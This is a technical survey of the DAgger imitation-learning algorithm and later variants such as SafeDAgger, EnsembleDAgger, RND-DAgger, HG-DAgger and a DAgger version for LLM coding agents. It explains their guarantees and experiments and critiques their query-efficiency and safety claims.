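# Extensions and critiques of Stéphane Ross's DAgger algorithm for imitation learning

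## How DAgger works and what it asks of the expert

Imitation learning trains a machine to perform a task from examples of how an expert performs it. Engineers use it when the right behavior is easier to show than to specify. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of robotic grasping, which is simple to demonstrate, although a reward function that produces a good grasp can be hard to write. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the imitation learning algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which they presented at a conference in 2011. Its central idea is to let the partly trained machine act and have the expert say what the right action would have been in the situations it gets into. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin,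 Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) credits DAgger with inspiring a broad family of later methods.

### Behavior cloning and compounding errors

In a car that steers itself by camera, the controller receives an image several times a second and returns a steering angle. The state is the car's situation at one moment (its position, its speed, the traffic around it), the action is the steering angle, and the policy is the rule that turns images into actions. A rollout is one run of a policy on the road, and the horizon, written T or, in some papers, H, is the number of steps in the task. The learner is the policy in training, and the expert is the person, program or trained model whose actions it should imitate.

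The obvious way to train the learner is behavior cloning. A human drives while a recorder stores each image with the steering angle the human chose, and supervised learning then fits a policy to these pairs. The expert provides nothing beyond this recording. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) traces the method back to ALVINN, a neural network with a single hidden layer that Dean Pomerleau trained to steer in the late 1980s.

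A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recording contains almost no examples of a car with two wheels over the line. The learner will eventually steer slightly wrong and drift toward the edge, where the images look unlike anything in training. It is then more likely to make another error and drift further out, a problem known as compounding error. Supervised learning theory normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, but here they don't, because the learner's actions determine what it sees next.

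Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let each step carry a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a rollout. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Over T steps, the chance that the learner makes an error is at most Tε. After the first error, the training data no longer constrain the learner, so each of the remaining steps, up to T, may incur the maximum cost of 1. Multiplying the two gives T²ε. If a wrong prediction did not affect later inputs, the extra cost would be only Tε.

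In the worst case, the learner's loss can nearly reach the T²ε bound. The lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning* contain a three-state example that can be read as a road with a junction. The correct turn leads onto a highway, where every step earns a reward of 1. The wrong turn leads into a side lane that earns nothing, and the learner stays there because it has no training data from the lane. If future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, the horizon T is about 100, and the expert spends 1 percent of its discounted time at the junction and the rest on the highway. Suppose a learner drives perfectly on the highway but turns the wrong way one time in ten. Its error rate ε on the expert's states is only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but each wrong turn loses the entire future reward of 99. The expected loss is therefore 9.9, close to the bound of T²ε = 10.

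### The algorithm

Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two remedies that train the learner on states it reaches itself. One of them, forward training, fits a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical when T is large. The other, SMILe, ends with a random mixture of policies, some of them worse than others. DAgger replaces both with a loop that returns a single ordinary policy:

1. The expert drives. The visited states and the expert's actions go into a dataset, and supervised learning fits a first policy to it. Up to this point the procedure is behavior cloning.
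2. The current policy goes out on the road, mixed with the expert. At each step the expert's action steers the car with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β.
3. The expert labels every state visited during these rollouts, whoever was steering. If the learner turned five degrees left where the expert would have turned ten degrees right, the dataset receives the image with the label "ten degrees right."
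4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and supervised learning fits the next policy to the whole collection. The loop then returns to step 2.

After N iterations, the procedure keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

Step 2 contains what later papers call a gating rule, which decides at each step whether the expert or the learner acts. DAgger's rule ignores the state of the car, and *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a weighted coin toss. DAgger mixes in the expert because the first policies make mistakes that lead to states a better policy would never reach, and labels from those states are largely wasted. Ross and colleagues start with β = 1 and then either reduce it by a constant factor each iteration or drop it to zero immediately. Their theory requires only that the average of β over all iterations tends to zero. If β stays at 1, the expert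 does all the driving and DAgger reduces to behavior cloning.

DAgger counters compounding error through the labels in step 3. Once the learner has drifted over the line in some rollout, the dataset contains that view of the road, labeled with the action the expert would take to get back.

### The guarantee

For this procedure Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough iterations, at least one of the policies it has produced satisfies

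J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with the horizon. The new quantity u is the recovery cost: the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. (Foster and colleagues write it μ and call it the recoverability parameter.) If a driver who finds the car over the line can bring it back within two steps, u is about 2. At the junction in the example above, everything depends on whether the side lane has a link back to the highway.

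One of the proof's two parts bounds the cost of the learner's errors. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in the states it visits itself, and consider a rollout in which it controls the first few steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later raises the expected cost by at most u times the chance that the learner errs at the added step. Moving it from the first step to the last therefore raises the expected cost by at most uTε.

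The remaining step is to find a learner with a low error rate on its own states. This looks circular, since the states depend on the policy and the policy depends on the states in its training data. DAgger addresses this with no-regret learning, which comes from online learning, a branch of theory that treats prediction as a game in rounds. In each round the player commits to a policy and only then sees the loss function that scores it, which an adversary may have chosen. Regret is the player's average loss minus the average loss of the fixed policy that would have done best over all the rounds. A no-regret algorithm drives regret to zero as the number of rounds grows.

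In DAgger, each iteration is a round, and the loss is the learner's disagreement with the expert on the states that the current policy has just visited. Refitting to all the data means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over all past rounds, a strategy called Follow-the-Leader. It is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). So if some policy in the learner's class could match the expert with error ε on the whole collection of states, DAgger's successive policies, each scored on its own states, will have an average error only slightly above ε. At least one of them must do as well as the average, and the theorem applies to that policy.

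With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound for behavior cloning allows an extra cost of 10, a tenth of the largest possible cost. If u = 2, the corresponding term for DAgger is 2 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.2. If u = T, as when a single mistake wrecks the car, the term is also 10, and the expert's extra labeling does not improve the bound. The 0.2 also leaves out the additive constant, which could easily exceed it. More iterations shrink that constant but require more labels.

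This comparison also favors DAgger more than it appears to, because the two ε are different quantities. In the bound for behavior cloning, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, which are mostly views from the middle of the lane. In DAgger's bound, it is the error of the best single policy on all the states that a succession of imperfect learners visited, and Ross and colleagues write it as ε_N. That policy has to fit both the lane and the ditch, so ε_N may not be as small as ε. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.001, DAgger's term with u = 2 would be back at 10.

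The guarantee above also assumes unlimited rollouts in each iteration. With a small fixed number of rollouts per iteration, the corresponding theorem requires on the order of u²T² iterations. For u = 2 and T = 100, that is 40,000 before constants, too many for a practical labeling effort. The theorems explain why the extra cost can grow in proportion to T instead of T², but the number of labels a real task takes has to be found by experiment. Foster and colleagues have since proved a smaller bound for behavior cloning too, which narrows the gap between the two methods' guarantees.

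### The racing game

The experiment that best matches the driving example used Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game like Mario Kart. A human expert supplied the steering as a joystick value between −1 and 1. The learner was a linear controller that took as input the colors of a game image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and updated the steering five times a second. Ross and colleagues chose a track that floats in space, where a bad turn sends the kart over the edge, and counted falls per lap. Each iteration was one lap, which produced about 1,000 labeled images. After the first lap, β was zero, so the learner did all the driving.

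Behavior cloning did not improve as the expert recorded more laps. The laps were nearly alike, and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With SMILe, the kart still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 iterations. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 iterations and never fell after 15, by which point the expert had provided about 15,000 labels.

A second experiment, on Super Mario Bros., used a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumps well before an obstacle, so a cloned Mario that ended up pressed against one had no example of what to do and often stayed stuck. DAgger's learner also got stuck in the early iterations, but the planner labeled those situations with the right actions, and the learner learned to get free. The choice of β made little difference as long as it fell quickly. Halving it each iteration gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage,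 and dropping it to zero at once gave 2,980, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. A slower decay, by a factor of 0.9, delayed learning markedly.

The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help predict the next letter. With supervised training on the correct previous letter, the learner identified 83.6 percent of characters correctly, compared with 85.5 percent with DAgger. Only a small part of the input in this task depends on the learner's earlier output, so errors compound little. All three experiments used linear learners, so they don't show how much of the advantage would remain with a deep network that can fit the expert's behavior far more closely.

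### What the expert has to supply

Racing games easily satisfy the conditions DAgger needs, and later researchers targeted those conditions. The most basic one, which the *Interactive Imitation Learning* slides call the method's key assumption, is that the expert must be available for a query at any time and in any state during training. A program running inside a simulator meets this condition, but a human driver meets it only for as long as someone pays for their time, and old recordings can't meet it at all.

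DAgger also needs a label for every state, however routine. Zhang and Cho measure this burden by the number of queries to the expert, which equals the number of training examples collected. On a long straight road, most of the expert's labels match what the learner would already have done.

The theorems also assume that the label is the action the expert would have taken. This is doubtful when the expert is a person, because most of the time they are steering a car that doesn't respond. Pilots who labeled drone flights in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) could easily tell whether to turn left or right but found it hard to judge how sharply.

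In early iterations, DAgger deliberately gives control to a learner that still drives badly. A kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it, but a failure on a physical machine can damage something or leave the robot unable to continue, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. Raising β gives the expert more control and makes the rollouts safer, but Kelly and colleagues doubt that every task has a value of β that is both safe enough and low enough to expose the learner to its own mistakes.

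Because the kart reappears after a fall, it loses only a moment rather than the rest of the lap, which keeps the recovery cost u small. Ross and colleagues argue that u stays small in many problems, where the expert can return to familiar states within a few steps, but they concede that it grows in proportion to T in the worst case. A car on a mountain road without a guardrail comes close to that case.

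## Experiments with programmed or trained experts: SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and fewer queries

Zhang and Cho built SafeDAgger on the idea that if a program could predict where the learner is about to go wrong, the expert would have to step in only there. Many later variants keep its basic form but use a different test for likely mistakes. Most of the experiments in this line use software as the expert. According to the blog post *safe dagger* (2020), this is probably the norm in machine learning papers that use DAgger. Researchers can count the queries to a program exactly, but the count is a poor measure of how much of a burden each query would be for a person.

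### SafeDAgger

SafeDAgger adds a second network, the safety classifier, which predicts from the camera image whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. Zhang and Cho train it on images that the expert has labeled, and count an image as unsafe if the squared difference between the two steering values exceeds a threshold τ of 0.0025. Steering runs from −1 to 1, so an image is safe if the two values differ by at most 0.05, one fortieth of the full range. After behavior cloning alone, 77.70 percent of the training examples were safe by this standard.

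During data collection, the learner drives in states the classifier marks as safe, and the expert takes over in those it marks as unsafe. Only the unsafe states go into the dataset, labeled with the actions the expert took while driving, and both networks are then retrained. However, if the classifier wrongly marks a state as safe, the expert neither takes over nor provides a label, so the learner's mistake there doesn't enter the data.

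Zhang and Cho tested the method in TORCS, a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a rule-based program that kept its lane, changed lanes to pass slower cars, or braked. The simulator gave the expert the car's exact position and the distances to other cars, while the learner received only a 160-by-72-pixel image. After an initial round of behavior cloning, three iterations added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples.

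By the end, SafeDAgger's learner drove the test tracks perfectly on its own, having improved much faster than DAgger's. With the classifier on and the expert available to take over, even the first cloned policy drove perfectly, but the expert had to drive 7.11 percent of the time on empty roads and 10.81 percent in traffic.

The paper's main claim is that SafeDAgger saves queries. For the DAgger baseline, Zhang and Cho let the learner drive alone, collected up to 390,000 states per iteration, and drew 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 of them at random for training, so both learners trained on the same number of new examples. The result is good evidence that SafeDAgger's examples were more useful than a random draw. It's weaker evidence that SafeDAgger saves queries, because a version of DAgger that labels only the random draw would need just as many. Full DAgger would have labeled up to 1.17 million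 states, but nobody trained that learner, so its performance is unknown. The count of 70,000 also leaves out the separate labeled set for the classifier. SafeDAgger's handovers alter which states the car reaches, and its selection alters which of them the learner trains on, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) contains a cleaner control for plain DAgger. A policy for retrieving objects from clutter succeeded in 66.7 percent of 511 test scenes when trained with 26,373 labels on states from the expert's rollouts, and in 87.8 percent when trained with the same number of labels on the learner's states. With 111,555 labels on the expert's states, it still succeeded in only 78.8 percent. So the choice of states can matter more than the number of labels, although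 this control doesn't test whether a classifier chooses well among the learner's states.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) counted queries directly in *LazyDAgger*, using trained policies as experts for three simulated walking and running robots. SafeDAgger needed about a tenth as many expert actions as DAgger. On the four-legged Ant, however, it queried the expert so rarely that its learner did worse than every other method tested, including behavior cloning. Hoque and colleagues suspect that SafeDAgger hands control back too early because it relies on the classifier's prediction even while the expert is in control, when the true discrepancy can be measured. Their own method, LazyDAgger, measures that discrepancy and returns control only when it falls below a second, stricter threshold. With noise added to the expert's actions to widen the range of states, this cut handovers by 46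 to 79 percent and matched or beat the other methods' scores.

Timing also matters because drivers can't take over instantly when signaled. In one additional run, Zhang and Cho trained the classifier to predict the discrepancy one second ahead and saw a similar trend. According to *TimelyDAgger* (2026), later work has rarely examined takeover timing separately.

### The claim to DAgger's guarantee

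Zhang and Cho write that SafeDAgger "inherits much of the theoretical guarantees" of DAgger if τ rises gradually. They argue that once τ exceeds the discrepancy in every state, the method reduces to DAgger with β = 0.

The claim that SafeDAgger reduces to DAgger when τ is high enough is correct about which policy drives. Every state then counts as safe, and the learner has control throughout, as in DAgger with β = 0. But SafeDAgger discards all safe states, so an accurate classifier would leave it with no new data and the learner would stop changing, whereas DAgger would label every state of the same rollout. Zhang and Cho's 2017 conference version, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, repeats the claim and leaves the selection step unchanged.

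A problem also arises before the limit. DAgger's proof needs the learner to have low average error over all the states it visits, but SafeDAgger trains on only some of them. Showing that the discarded states are harmless because the discrepancy there was below τ would require a bound on the classifier's mistakes and some assurance that retraining on the hard states doesn't raise the error on the easy ones. Zhang and Cho supply neither. They kept τ fixed in their experiments, so the good results on the track neither depend on the claim nor support it.

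### EnsembleDAgger

A small discrepancy can be a coincidence. A learner that has never seen a stretch of road may still happen to output nearly the expert's steering angle, and a gating rule that looks only at the discrepancy would give it control. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a second condition. Their learner is an ensemble, a set of networks with different random starting weights that train on the same task. In familiar states the networks tend to agree, and in unfamiliar ones they tend to scatter. The learner acts only if it passes both of these tests:

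- **Discrepancy rule:** the squared distance between the ensemble's mean action and the expert's action is at most τ.
- **Doubt rule:** the variance of the networks' actions is at most a second threshold, χ.

In an invented example of one step, five networks output steering values of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the learner's mean action is 0.10. The expert would steer 0.14. The squared gap is 0.04² = 0.0016, which is below SafeDAgger's threshold of 0.0025, so the discrepancy rule lets the learner act. The networks' distances from their mean are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a variance of 0.40 / 5 = 0.08. If χ is 0.05, the variance is too high for the doubt rule, and the expert takes the step. The mean was close to the expert's action mostly by luck, since two of the networks would have steered in the opposite direction.

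Menda and colleagues first looked for such lucky matches with a simulated pendulum, whose state is just an angle and a speed and can therefore be plotted in two dimensions. They set the two thresholds so that each rule, used alone, let the learner act in the same share of states. Under the doubt rule, those states lay close to the ones the expert had labeled, while under the discrepancy rule they were scattered, some in dangerous regions where the learner's output happened to match the expert's. In a second test, with fixed thresholds and 30 repetitions, the doubt rule always kept the pendulum within the region from which the expert could recover. The discrepancy rule allowed failures at both settings tested, and the stricter setting reduced them but hindered learning.

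The larger test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motor commands, and a trained policy as the expert. The doubt rule again produced better learners for the same drop in the score that learner and expert earned together during training. Combining the two rules always raised this joint score, but it noticeably improved the learner at only one of the five settings, and the gain there was small. HalfCheetah has no clear equivalent of a crash, so the joint score is only a rough measure of safety.

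A year earlier, *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) had measured the learner's uncertainty with a single network. It ran the network many times on the same input, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and let the learner act if enough of the resulting actions were close to the expert's. On HalfCheetah, this kept the combined score of expert and learner at the level of the expert alone, while the learner improved about as fast as with the other DAgger variants. In a second task, a simulated car had to leave a room using noisy distance readings. DropoutDAgger remained safe there too and trained the best learner.

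The "SafeDAgger" in both of these comparisons is an idealized version that obtains the expert's action at every step and computes the true discrepancy without a classifier. Other papers use the name for different rules. *ASkDAgger* (2025), for example, uses it for a rule based on the learner's estimates of how valuable an action is. A poor score for SafeDAgger in a later paper may therefore be weak evidence about the method tested in TORCS.

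EnsembleDAgger uses familiarity as a proxy for safety. Menda and colleagues point out that this works when the expert stays away from danger, so that dangerous states are also unfamiliar. In some tasks, however, the expert has to pass close to danger to reach its goal. A driver who crosses a narrow bridge on every lap will produce many images of it, so the ensemble will agree about the steering where a small error is most dangerous. The discrepancy rule limits the damage, but it uses the same threshold τ on the bridge as on an empty highway. ThriftyDAgger, as the survey *Physical AI* describes it, adds an estimate of the chance of completing the task, which can identify states that are familiar but risky. Menda and colleagues also left open how to choose the thresholds. Kelly and colleagues later derived a doubt threshold from the moments when human drivers took over.

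EnsembleDAgger needs an action from the expert at every step, whichever rule it checks first. Menda and colleagues mention that the expert needs to answer only when the learner passes the doubt rule, which would save queries. But when the learner passes, the discrepancy rule compares its action with the expert's, and when it fails, the expert has to drive. The algorithm also stores an expert label for every state, and Menda and colleagues say in a footnote that minimizing queries during a rollout is not a concern. Saving queries would require dropping the discrepancy rule and calling the expert only when doubt is high. They did test the doubt rule alone, but still with a label for every state, so their results don't show how well a learner would do with fewer labels.

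### Unfamiliar states and blended control

Discrepancy can also be large when nothing is wrong. If a driver can pass an obstacle on either side, the learner may choose left and the expert right, and the rule will flag a problem that more data can't fix. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives this as a reason why comparing actions leads to unnecessary queries.

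Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) introduced RND-DAgger in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*. It uses only the state to determine when the expert should take over. One network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained to reproduce its output on the states in the dataset. The second network's error is low on states like those in the dataset and high on others, so it measures how unfamiliar a state is without requiring an action from the expert. When the error crosses a threshold, the expert takes over and keeps control until the states have been familiar for a minimum number of consecutive steps.

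Biré and colleagues compared the methods on a racing game, HalfCheetah and a 3D maze, using a trained or programmed expert for each. On HalfCheetah, RND-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger had nearly the same score. The table gives the results for the other two tasks. Expert time counts every step at which the expert had to supply an action. The middle row shows EnsembleDAgger with RND-DAgger's minimum expert time added.

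| Method | Race: laps completed | Race: expert time | Maze: goals reached | Maze: expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 95.2% | 52.3 min | 62.6% | 85.7 min |
| EnsembleDAgger with minimum expert time | 93.5% | 30.4 min | 70.7% | 80.2 min |
| RND-DAgger | 94.4% | 27.8 min | 71.7% | 27.0 min |

RND-DAgger also needed far fewer handovers in the race, 368 compared with EnsembleDAgger's 2,785. But much of that gain may come from the minimum expert time rather than from measuring unfamiliarity. When EnsembleDAgger used the same minimum, its count fell to 77, because the expert hardly ever gave the car back, and its success in the maze rose almost to RND-DAgger's level. The state-based rule does clearly save about two thirds of the expert's time in the maze, because the expert can be idle while the learner is in control.

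An abrupt switch between two controllers can throw a moving robot off balance, so *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) replaces the switch with a weighted compromise between the expert's action and those of ten ensemble members. The expert's weight grows when the ensemble is unsure or far from the expert's choice. Training also keeps the ensemble's spread near its threshold, and slowly varying noise makes the robot explore. In three simulations with trained experts, CubeDAgger's learners withstood random disturbances better than EnsembleDAgger's, and performance during data collection fell less than it did with EnsembleDAgger at its more permissive setting. On a real four-legged robot with a human expert, 30 minutes of training led to 8 successes in 15 attempts at scooping up three balls. The method does not reduce queries, since the expert still has to act at every step.

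### Language-model agents

Language-model agents already have an expert that can answer at any time, a larger model. An agent works through a task in turns, each time writing some reasoning and a command, such as opening a file or running a test, and then reading the output. An early mistake can send all the later turns down the wrong path, which is another case of compounding error. The larger model can read the same history and write what it would do next.

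Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained learners with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 2,338 software repair tasks from SWE-Gym, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the expert. As in the original DAgger, a weighted coin toss decides whether the learner or the expert takes each turn, and the expert labels every turn by writing its own version. In a second variant, the learner takes the first turns and the expert finishes the task. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a similar handover.

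The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports where a fix counts only if it passes the project's tests. Li and colleagues could run 466 of its 500 tasks.

| Training method | Solved, 4B learner | Solved, 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behavior cloning on successful expert rollouts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
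| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The method that scored closest to DAgger was on-policy distillation, in which the learner takes every turn and training moves its word probabilities toward the expert's. DAgger scored 3.9 points higher with the smaller learner and 3.6 points higher with the larger, a difference of about 18 and 17 tasks. On 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, it solved one more task with the smaller learner and three more with the larger. With one reported score per method, differences this small could partly be due to chance. The reinforcement learning baseline was trained on only 293 tasks, so its low score is weak evidence about that approach in general.

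A comparison with matched amounts of training data strengthens the case against behavior cloning. On a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the cloned 4B learner's score peaked at 20 percent and then slipped to 19 as data grew, while the DAgger learner's score rose to 26. Li and colleagues also measured how far each learner's word choices were from the expert's in situations the learner had reached itself. With more training, this distance shrank and then grew again for the cloned learner but stayed low for the DAgger learner, as one would expect if DAgger reduces compounding errors.

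The procedure is a cautious version of DAgger. The expert takes 100 percent of the turns in the first iteration, 80 percent in the second and 60 percent in the last three. Li and colleagues keep the expert this involved because a weak learner acting alone often gets stuck early, and the expert then ends up labeling hopeless situations. The original theorem doesn't cover this schedule, because it requires the expert's average share to tend to zero. Li and colleagues also drop every rollout that ends without a valid submission, which removes some of the failures that DAgger was designed to learn from.

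Using a model as the expert largely answers the objection about access. The model can label any state, and a failed rollout in a software sandbox breaks nothing. It only needs to supply text, so a commercial model that hides its word probabilities would also work. The labels still take computing time. Each iteration covers 512 tasks with up to 100 turns each, so five iterations could require as many as 256,000 expert turns, and the model has to read a long history before writing each one. Li and colleagues list this computing time as a limitation, along with the need for a stronger model.

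Even when an expert is available, its labels can be wrong. When Li and colleagues ran the expert on the training tasks to collect data for behavior cloning, only 684 of its rollouts passed the tests, about 29 percent of the tasks. Behavior cloning used only those successes, but DAgger's learner imitates the expert's proposed turn whether or not it leads to a solution. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects to using DAgger for such agents because the expert can be wrong and because many actions turn out to be good or bad only several turns later. *When and What to Teach* (2026), which studies web agents with a limited budget for expert help, proposes a gate that decides when to query the expert. The gate uses the outcomes of earlier attempts to estimate whether the expert could solve the task the learner is failing, and so whether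 a query is worthwhile.

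## Studies with human experts: HG-DAgger and the burden of labeling

Researchers raise three complaints about using DAgger with human experts: people steer badly when the machine doesn't respond to them, control that switches at random feels like a lag, and labeling every state is tiring. Papers often make these complaints together, but the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have measured the bad steering. The evidence for lag is mostly one group's interpretation of a learning curve, and hardly anyone has tested whether labeling tires people.

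### Steering a machine that doesn't respond

Ross and several colleagues ran into the problem when they used DAgger to teach a small drone to dodge trees, as they describe in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*. After the first iteration, the learner flew the drone while a pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on the flight. Pilots tended to turn too hard, and they reacted late because they had to respond to whatever the drone suddenly did.

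The researchers added a line to the camera image showing roughly where the pilot's command would take the drone, and they let pilots label a replay at a third of real speed. Pilots could also take over or force a landing before a crash, which kept some of the most dangerous states out of the data.

DAgger worked with these changes. After three iterations indoors, among plastic trees, the pilot no longer had to step in. In a dense forest, after 1.2 km of training flights, the drone flew about 40 m between failures, compared with about 80 m for the pilot. There are no figures comparing labels made with and without the line, so the oversteering is only an observation, but it comes from DAgger's inventors, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

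Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, measured the effect. Ten Berkeley students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a gamepad. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, used a mouse to label 40 of the learner's rollouts on half-speed video. Each student's data trained two deep networks, one on all 60 demonstrations and the other on the first 20 demonstrations plus the 40 labeled rollouts. The networks trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and those trained with DAgger-style labels about 40 percent.

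The gap could come from bad labels or from harder states, since a learner that pushes past the cluster has to back up or turn sharply, which a good demonstration never requires. To test the labels alone, Laskey and colleagues had five of the students steer the arm through five demonstrations each and then try to reproduce their own commands in the labeling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm. The commands differed even though the students had just handled the same situations themselves, although the change from gamepad to mouse may account for part of the mismatch.

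Random mistakes in labels matter less than consistent ones. In 100 simulated grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues made the expert's labels random 30 percent of the time. With decision trees as learners, both DAgger and behavior cloning still reached the expert's performance, but needed more data. More labels don't correct a consistent bias such as oversteering, because the learner learns to oversteer too.

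The racing game experiments used only linear learners, so they left open whether DAgger's advantage depends on the type of learner. In the grid worlds, with perfect labels, DAgger clearly beat behavior cloning when the learner was linear, but the advantage disappeared with the more flexible decision trees. In another simulation, DAgger did worse than behavior cloning. A robot had to reach a target, and its mass quadrupled in a region beyond the target that good demonstrations never entered. A linear learner could match the expert on the demonstrations, but DAgger took it into the heavy region, where it had to fit one rule to two kinds of motion. The learner was too simple to do this well, which made the error ε_N in DAgger's bound larger.

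### Lag and fatigue

DAgger randomly chooses at each step whether the human expert or the learner controls the car, so the car responds to the driver's steering at some steps and not at others. Kelly and colleagues argue that this feels like a delay in the controls and changes how people steer. They cite aviation research suggesting that pilots who sense they have lost some control over an aircraft may overcorrect and set off oscillations.

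Kelly and colleagues' own evidence comes from a simulated driving task in which DAgger's learner became erratic in the later rounds. The human's share of control fell from 85 to about 44 percent over five rounds, and they hypothesize that perceived lag had begun to spoil the human's labels. But this decline also gave a half-trained learner more of the driving, which could cause trouble even with perfect labels. A run with a programmed expert on the same schedule would have helped separate the two explanations. The studies with drone pilots and Berkeley students can't separate them either, because the learner had control throughout the labeled rollouts.

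Laskey and colleagues argue that choosing a command takes extra mental effort when people can't see its effect. Their sessions lasted two hours on average, but they didn't measure fatigue or report whether the labels got worse over time. Labeling thousands of states is very likely tiring, but these experiments don't show how much fatigue harms the learner.

### HG-DAgger

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) lets the human decide who drives, instead of choosing at random. The learner drives until the human thinks the car is getting into danger. The human then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. In the test car, the human took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button.

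The program records labels only during these interventions, because the human isn't steering while the learner drives. Kelly and colleagues reason that a driver with uninterrupted control feels the car respond and therefore steers normally. The labels should then be as good as those in a demonstration, and they cover recoveries that demonstrations rarely contain.

The method also produces the doubt threshold that EnsembleDAgger lacked. The learner is again an ensemble, and its doubt is the square root of v₁² + v₂², where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the networks' steering and speed commands. The program logs the doubt each time the human takes over. The threshold is the mean of the last quarter of the log, because the earlier entries come from weaker versions of the learner. Kelly and colleagues use the threshold to assess the finished learner, but not to decide when to hand over control,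 which they leave to future work.

The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane, one-way road. The learner received measurements such as the car's speed and its distances to the lane edges and the next obstacles, so it didn't have to interpret images. All three methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels, then added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. The last HG-DAgger round added fewer because the driver had little left to correct.

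In simulation, HG-DAgger's learner improved faster and more steadily than those trained with behavior cloning or DAgger. Kelly and colleagues then trained and tested policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The behavior cloning policy had one collision and six road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the HG-DAgger policy had none. The reported rates imply that the behavior cloning and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometer. One collision and one departure are too few to establish that HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further testing. HG-DAgger's distribution of steering angles was also 21.1 percent closer to the human's than DAgger's was.

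The test of the doubt threshold gave a clearer result. In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the trained learner in states with doubt below the threshold and in otherwise similar states with doubt above it. From the low-doubt states, it had about one-twelfth as many collisions per meter and one-twentieth as many road departures. So the threshold learned from human takeovers identifies states where this learner is likely to fail, at least on this simulated road.

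With HG-DAgger, people don't have to label every state, but they have to watch the whole time. A driver may watch an hour of good driving and provide very few labels. Kelly and colleagues note that the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognize danger and react quickly.

### Learning from the moments without intervention

Like SafeDAgger, HG-DAgger loses DAgger's guarantee, because it has no labels for the stretches when the learner is driving. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of what can go wrong. At a junction, the learner can turn left into trouble or right to safety. The expert takes over only after a left turn, so the interventions show how to handle the trouble but not that the learner should have turned right, and a learner that copies them perfectly could still turn left every time.

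The example assumes that interventions are the only training data. Kelly and colleagues also keep their initial demonstrations, which would teach the right turn if they included that junction. The flaw therefore matters most in places the demonstrations did not cover.

Expert Intervention Learning, or EIL, also uses the stretches that HG-DAgger discards. The learner assigns a cost to every action in every state and picks the cheapest. Training adjusts the costs to meet three conditions, where B is a fixed threshold:

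- **No intervention:** the learner's actions were good enough, so their cost should be at most B.
- **Just before a takeover:** the learner's last few actions were bad, so their cost should be above B.
- **During the intervention:** the human's action should cost less than any alternative.

Spencer and colleagues apply DAgger's no-regret argument to the combined training loss. The resulting guarantee covers avoiding situations that require intervention as well as imitating the expert's recoveries, but only to the standard of driving well enough that the expert does not step in.

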